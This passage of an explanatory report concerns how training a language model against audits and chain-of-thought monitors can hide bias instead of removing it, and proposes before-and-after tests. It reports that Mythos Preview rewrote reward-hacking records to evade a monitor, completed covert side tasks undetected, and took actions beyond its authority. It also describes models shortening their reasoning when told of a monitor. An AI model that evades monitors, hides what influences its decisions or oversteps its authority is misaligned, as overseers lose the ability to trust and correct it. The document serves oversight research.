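Volkswagen's supervisors knew which test regulators would use and had engineers write software to defeat it. Training involves no such plan. It makes high-scoring behavior more common, whether that behavior removes an influence or hides it. The Volkswagen case therefore illustrates well how a system can behave differently in tests, but it provides little evidence of how often training would produce such a system.

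The old audit market in Gujarat is a closer match, because it could favor false reports even if no auditor decided to start cheating. Suppose that 40 plants exceed the limit. Half of them start with strict auditors, who report every violation, and half with lenient auditors, who report none. Each year, every plant that receives a bad report chooses a new auditor and has an even chance of getting a lenient one. The strict auditors will report 20 violations in the first year and, on average, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. All 40 plants still exceed the limit, and no auditor has changed its methods. Hidden influence can spread through training in much the same way, because training reinforces the attempts that get past a monitor.

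Firms and models also learn about audits differently. A firm can read the rules and prepare for an audit it has never faced. Training can't directly reward a model for passing an audit that wasn't used in training, so such an audit should be harder for a model to game than for a firm, unless the model has learned to recognize tests in general. But a model gets much more feedback on the audits used in its training. Volkswagen applied for a certificate once for each model year and group of vehicles, whereas a model may receive a score for each of a great many attempts. Training can therefore lead it to exploit a weakness in the audit that nobody would have thought to look for.

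Deterrence doesn't carry over well to trained models either. The plants in Gujarat cut their emissions because they expected to be punished if they didn't. The prospect of an audit doesn't change a model's parameters after training. Auditing a released loan model could lead the lender to retrain or replace it, but the model would keep making the same decisions until then.

The company that builds the model does respond to such threats, and it may have its own reasons to game the audit. People can build machine-learning models that look fair to an auditor but are unfair in use. An outside auditor therefore has to consider the developer's incentives as well as the effects of training, which is one argument for independent evaluators of AI companies.

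In other respects, a developer has a much easier task than a regulator. Duflo and colleagues could not observe the same plant under both audit systems at once, so they needed hundreds of plants and random assignment to estimate the reform's effect. A developer can save a copy of the loan model before training, then give the saved and trained versions the same applications. They can change only the sentence about religion and repeat the test thousands of times.

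A developer can also inspect a model's activations, but researchers can interpret only parts of a large model, whereas Volkswagen's engineers could read and explain the program they had written. Investigators also had emails, including one from 2006 in which an engineer warned colleagues that a version of the software borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating. The nearest equivalent for a model is its written reasoning, which may leave out the influence the developer is looking for.

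### Lessons that still apply

In each case, researchers discovered the gaming with a measurement that the firm or public body had no reason to manipulate. Nobody had tuned Volkswagen's cars to pass a road test with portable instruments, and no county's legal status depended on satellite readings. Repeating the original measurement would have been much less useful. A developer would likewise learn little by running the training audit again on more cases of the same kind.

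An independent check doesn't have to cover everything if nobody can predict what it will include. The backchecks in Gujarat covered only a fifth of the readings, but an auditor who invented numbers couldn't know which ones the colleges would repeat. The American air monitors covered a similar share of days, one in six, but they followed a published schedule, and polluters adjusted to it. An audit of a loan model is similarly predictable if it always states the applicant's religion in the same sentence and the same place.

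Pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just under the legal limit, which suggests another check. Arcuschin and colleagues' audit also has a cutoff, at a mention rate of 30%, and few of the rates they found were close to it. If many of a model's mention rates were just above 30% after training, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the model had adapted to the cutoff. The absence of a cluster would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because Volkswagen's cars passed their tests and no such pattern exposed the cheating.

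The most useful lesson from Gujarat may be to reward accurate reporting separately from good results. Auditors in the new system earned more when their reports matched the backchecks, whether or not the plant passed. OpenAI's confession training follows the same principle.

But honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only because the regulator could use them to punish the plants, and a developer can't easily do the same with a model. The auditor and the plant were separate, so punishing the plant didn't make the auditor less honest. In a language model, the same parameters usually make the decision and write the report, so penalizing the loan model for admitting that religion influenced it could just make it admit this less often.

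## Telling removal from hiding after training, and what developers do

A model trained to pass an audit will score well on it whether the influence is gone or only harder to see. To find out which, a developer has to measure things the training did not reward and compare the results with those from a copy saved before that training. Suppose a model screens job applicants, and an audit that swaps the names on résumés finds that it favors women. The developer trains the model on the audit's score, and the score improves.

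### A test protocol

The developer could then put the saved copy and the trained model through the same steps.

1. Measure the effect and the mentions separately. The effect is the gap in interview rates between the female and male versions of a résumé. The mention rate is how often the reasoning names gender as a factor, counted only where changing the gender changed the decision.
2. Reveal gender in new ways: in different words, in other parts of the résumé, and through proxies such as a women's rowing team.
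3. Add what a real employer would include, such as a full job advertisement and a limit on the number of interviews.
4. Include cases in which the detail ought to matter.
5. Train a control copy on the same data and with the same task reward, but without the audit's score.
6. Run a held-out audit of a different kind, whose cases and method played no part in training or in choosing between versions.
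7. Repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning.

In the first step, the developer should record changed decisions in each direction, as Imran and colleagues did, because equal numbers of opposite changes would leave no gap.

The term "held-out" can also mislead, because it can mean either new questions or new kinds of cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* recommends that researchers state which they mean. Passing a test on new résumés with the same swapped names would show only that the model hadn't memorized particular applicants.

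The fourth step checks whether the model has learned to ignore too much. A model trained to stop favoring Spanish speakers for jobs that don't require Spanish should still favor them for jobs as interpreters. Gupta and colleagues counted a fix as selective if it cut the effect of wrong cues by at least 5 percentage points and the effect of right cues by no more than half as much. For example, a fix that cut the effect of wrong cues by 30 points could cut the effect of right cues by at most 15.

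The control matters because extra training can change a model's response to a cue even when the training data contains no cues. Gupta and colleagues trained copies of their models on the models' own answers to ordinary questions. This alone reduced how often Gemma followed the training cue by two thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama follow cues more often. Without a control copy, a developer would have credited BCT with the whole reduction on Gemma.

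Which audits count as a different kind depends on the training. If the developer penalized mentions of gender, comparing the model's decisions on paired résumés is a good held-out audit. If the developer rewarded equal decisions on paired résumés, the held-out audit could compare the model's two explanations for each pair, or the scores it gives to candidates it would reject either way.

Developers need to retest a model after further training because that training can bring an influence back, as it did in Turpin and colleagues' experiment when the reward favored following cues. Even harmless training can have some effect. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions, the influence of cues outside the original training data rose more in some of the treated models than in the untreated one. The developer should therefore give the saved copy the same extra training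 before comparing the two models.

Small technical choices can also change the verdict. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the answer they read from the model's first token disagreed with its full written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. Merging the newly trained parameters into the model at lower numerical precision changed the results for 48 of 51 trained versions by more than the tolerance they had set in advance. The developer should therefore test the exact version that employers will use, and have it answer the same way it will answer them.

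The test prompts should also not mention that anyone is reading the reasoning. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can shorten its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor.

### An invented example

Suppose the training audit swaps only names, while the held-out audit uses résumés that omit names but reveal gender through clubs and colleges. The numbers that follow are invented.

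| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap on the trained audit** | 5 points | 1 point |
| **Gap on the held-out audit** | 5 points | 4 points |
| **Mention rate on the held-out audit** | 40% | 5% |

The developer would conclude from the first row alone that training had removed four fifths of the bias. The second row shows that this is true mainly for names, since a candidate from the women's rowing team gets nearly the same advantage as before. The third row shows that the remaining bias is now much harder to notice in the model's reasoning.

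For simplicity, we can ignore decisions that flip by chance and assume that gender only ever helps women. Before training, gender decided 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs, and the model mentioned gender in 20 of them and omitted it in 30. After training, gender decided 40, and the model mentioned it in 2 and omitted it in 38. Total bias fell, but the number of decisions with unmentioned bias rose from 30 to 38.

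Training could also lower the mention rate by fixing mainly the decisions in which the model used to mention gender, but that can't explain a fall this large. The number of decisions that gender changes fell only from 50 to 40. Even if the model had mentioned gender in all 10 of the fixed decisions, it would still mention it in 10 of the remaining 40, or 25%. A rate of 5% means that the model also stopped mentioning gender in decisions that gender still changes, or that gender now affects some decisions it didn't affect before and the model doesn't mention it.

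The control copy helps identify why the mention rate fell. If the control's rate also fell to 5%, something other than the audit's score was responsible, such as the reasoning getting shorter overall. If it stayed near 40%, the audit's score probably taught the model to leave gender out.

Other results on the held-out audit would call for different responses.

| Gap after training | Mention rate | What it implies |
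|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | Any | Training removed most of the influence, and too few cases remain to judge the mention rate well |
| **4 points** | 40% | The fix is narrow, but a monitor can find the remaining influence as easily as before |
| **4 points** | 90% | The model has learned to admit an influence that the developer still has to remove, unless it now blames gender for everything |
| **4 points** | 5% | The fix is narrow, and the developer can no longer rely on the reasoning to find what remains |

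OpenAI notes that as models misbehave less often in tests, the tests provide less evidence about whether a monitor would catch the misbehavior. This is a general version of the problem in the first row.

The developer would also need a large sample. With 2,500 pairs, and decisions that flip as often as in the illustrative loan audit, each gap has a standard error of about 0.75 points. The difference between 1 point on one audit and 4 on the held-out audit is then fairly clear, but the held-out audit's drop from 5 points to 4 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point drop, the developer would need about 22,000 pairs. Without a sample that large, the developer should treat the bias on the held-out audit as unchanged.

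### What developers say about training the reasoning

The largest AI companies have taken positions on excluding a model's reasoning from what they reward or penalize in training. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model "can think whatever it wants and not be punished". OpenAI expects a model trained this way to have little incentive to disguise its reasoning.

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it does not train against monitors that read a model's chain of thought or activations, with two exceptions. In the first, it deliberately used filters with access to the reasoning to help select some training examples from earlier models. The second was an error in the reward code.

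Anthropic also acknowledges that each new Claude model learns early in training from transcripts of earlier models, and that this chain goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company that has stopped training its models' reasoning can therefore still pass on habits from when it did.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to continue training or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

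Korbak and colleagues don't propose an absolute ban on training the reasoning. A developer who wants to keep harmful information out of the reasoning could estimate how much this would reduce monitorability, then compare that with showing users a cleaned-up summary. The recommendations come from individual researchers and don't bind their employers. Google has since joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to raw chains of thought from the companies' most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

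### When the reasoning reached the reward by accident

Anthropic's error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating computer programs, office work and a small set of science and math tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6's training, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been an input to its reward, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. OpenAI had a comparable accident, described earlier, in which a grader had access to GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning.

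A developer could catch the larger errors with little effort. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes include the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples shows the problem is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If only one in 10,000 episodes does, the same check has about a 1% chance of finding it. For smaller errors, the developer can run a paired audit on the grader instead of the model, changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

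It is much harder to tell whether an accident did any damage. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, the model carried out a secret side task without detection in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, up from roughly zero in earlier models. The error may have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview is also more capable than those models in general.

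OpenAI had better evidence, because its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in the score. Redwood Research judged in its review that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. Some doubt remains because even rare penalties could add up over a long training run. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons.

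Redwood Research also warns against focusing only on these accidents, because training on earlier models' outputs, or rewarding answers in ways that also change the reasoning, may harm monitorability more than a small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI has since built a system that automatically checks for rewards based on the reasoning, which could prevent more accidents but not these indirect effects.

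### Whether to train on some detectors and hold others back

Mowshowitz would keep every such detector out of training and would also rule out indirect uses, such as fixes guided by a monitor's findings. Mowshowitz accepts that this policy has a downside but thinks it is worthwhile, because for most important tasks a slightly more reliable model would justify several times the computing cost.

One argument for training on some detectors is that it can help, as it did early in Baker and colleagues' experiment. A developer who refuses to train on any detector gives up this improvement and may release a model with more bias. Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who supports the policy but warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning.

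Anthropic's practice is stricter than Kokotajlo's compromise of training on some detectors and reserving others, but it still makes use of what its detectors find. It separates three sets of data, much as machine learning researchers separate training, validation and test data:

- The monitors and audits that discover problems form the test set, and Anthropic doesn't train against them or use them to refine a fix.
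- When they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple test that reproduces it, and use that test to compare possible fixes.
- The training data for the fix comes from a third source, unlike either of the others.

Anthropic followed part of this approach after Mythos Preview took actions beyond its authority during early internal use. It created new training tasks that penalized such actions, without checking them against its evaluations along the way. The tasks did not reward completing the work, so the model could not get more reward by taking the same actions covertly. Anthropic has deliberately left some other problems unfixed, including how models behave when they discover wrongdoing, because it hasn't yet studied the causes deeply enough.

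Which detector to train a hiring model against depends on how easily the developer could replace it. If evidence disappears from the model's reasoning, every monitor that reads the reasoning loses it. But a developer who trains on paired decisions, for example with rate matching, can still write new pairs with different proxies. This favors training on decisions and using the reasoning only for checks, although rewarding decisions can also change the reasoning.

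### How repeated use wears out a held-out audit

Keeping an audit out of training keeps it reliable only if the developer rarely acts on the result. Suppose the hiring model fails a held-out audit, and the team changes the training data, retrains the model and repeats the audit until a version passes. The audit has in effect become a training signal, because the team used it to select a model, even though no algorithm adjusted the model to raise its score.

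Repeating the audit on new résumés would usually expose a model that passed by luck, as in the earlier comparison of ten checkpoints, but not one that passed because of a blind spot in the audit. If the audit always reveals gender through clubs, the team may end up with a model that ignores clubs but responds to employment gaps. That model will keep passing however many new résumés the audit uses.

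Anthropic measured how much a monitor weakens when a model gets feedback from it. It took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the hacking was less noticeable. With one attempt, the model lowered the detection rates by 1% to 60%, but none fell so low that Anthropic would treat it as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model lowered the detection rates that far for about 40% of the hacks.

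Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against this monitor. A team that repairs a model after each failed audit learns far less than Mythos Preview did, but it still learns something each time. The team can slow this by recording every use of the audit and seeing only whether the model passed, not the cases it failed. Once a result has guided a fix, the audit becomes a validation test, and the developer needs a new audit. Preferably, someone outside the team should write it and keep its cases secret.

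### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses problems that arise earlier in development. Testing only the final version also prevents evaluators from comparing the model before and after training.

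In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

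The arrangement with Accenture raises the same problem as in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

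OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to relevant checkpoints and monitoring records.
- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert human control. One of its questions, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
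- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training.

METR's access to checkpoints makes a before-and-after comparison possible, and Transluce's review could show whether OpenAI's tests have stopped working. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

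Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, its six evaluators have four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The evaluators can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

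OpenAI's announced assessments focus more on subversion, deception and reward hacking than on bias in hiring or lending, so an employer can't assume that they cover its own use of a model. The assessments can also influence training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use its findings to improve their models. This may well make the models safer, but any test used to guide those improvements will no longer be a held-out audit of the improved models.
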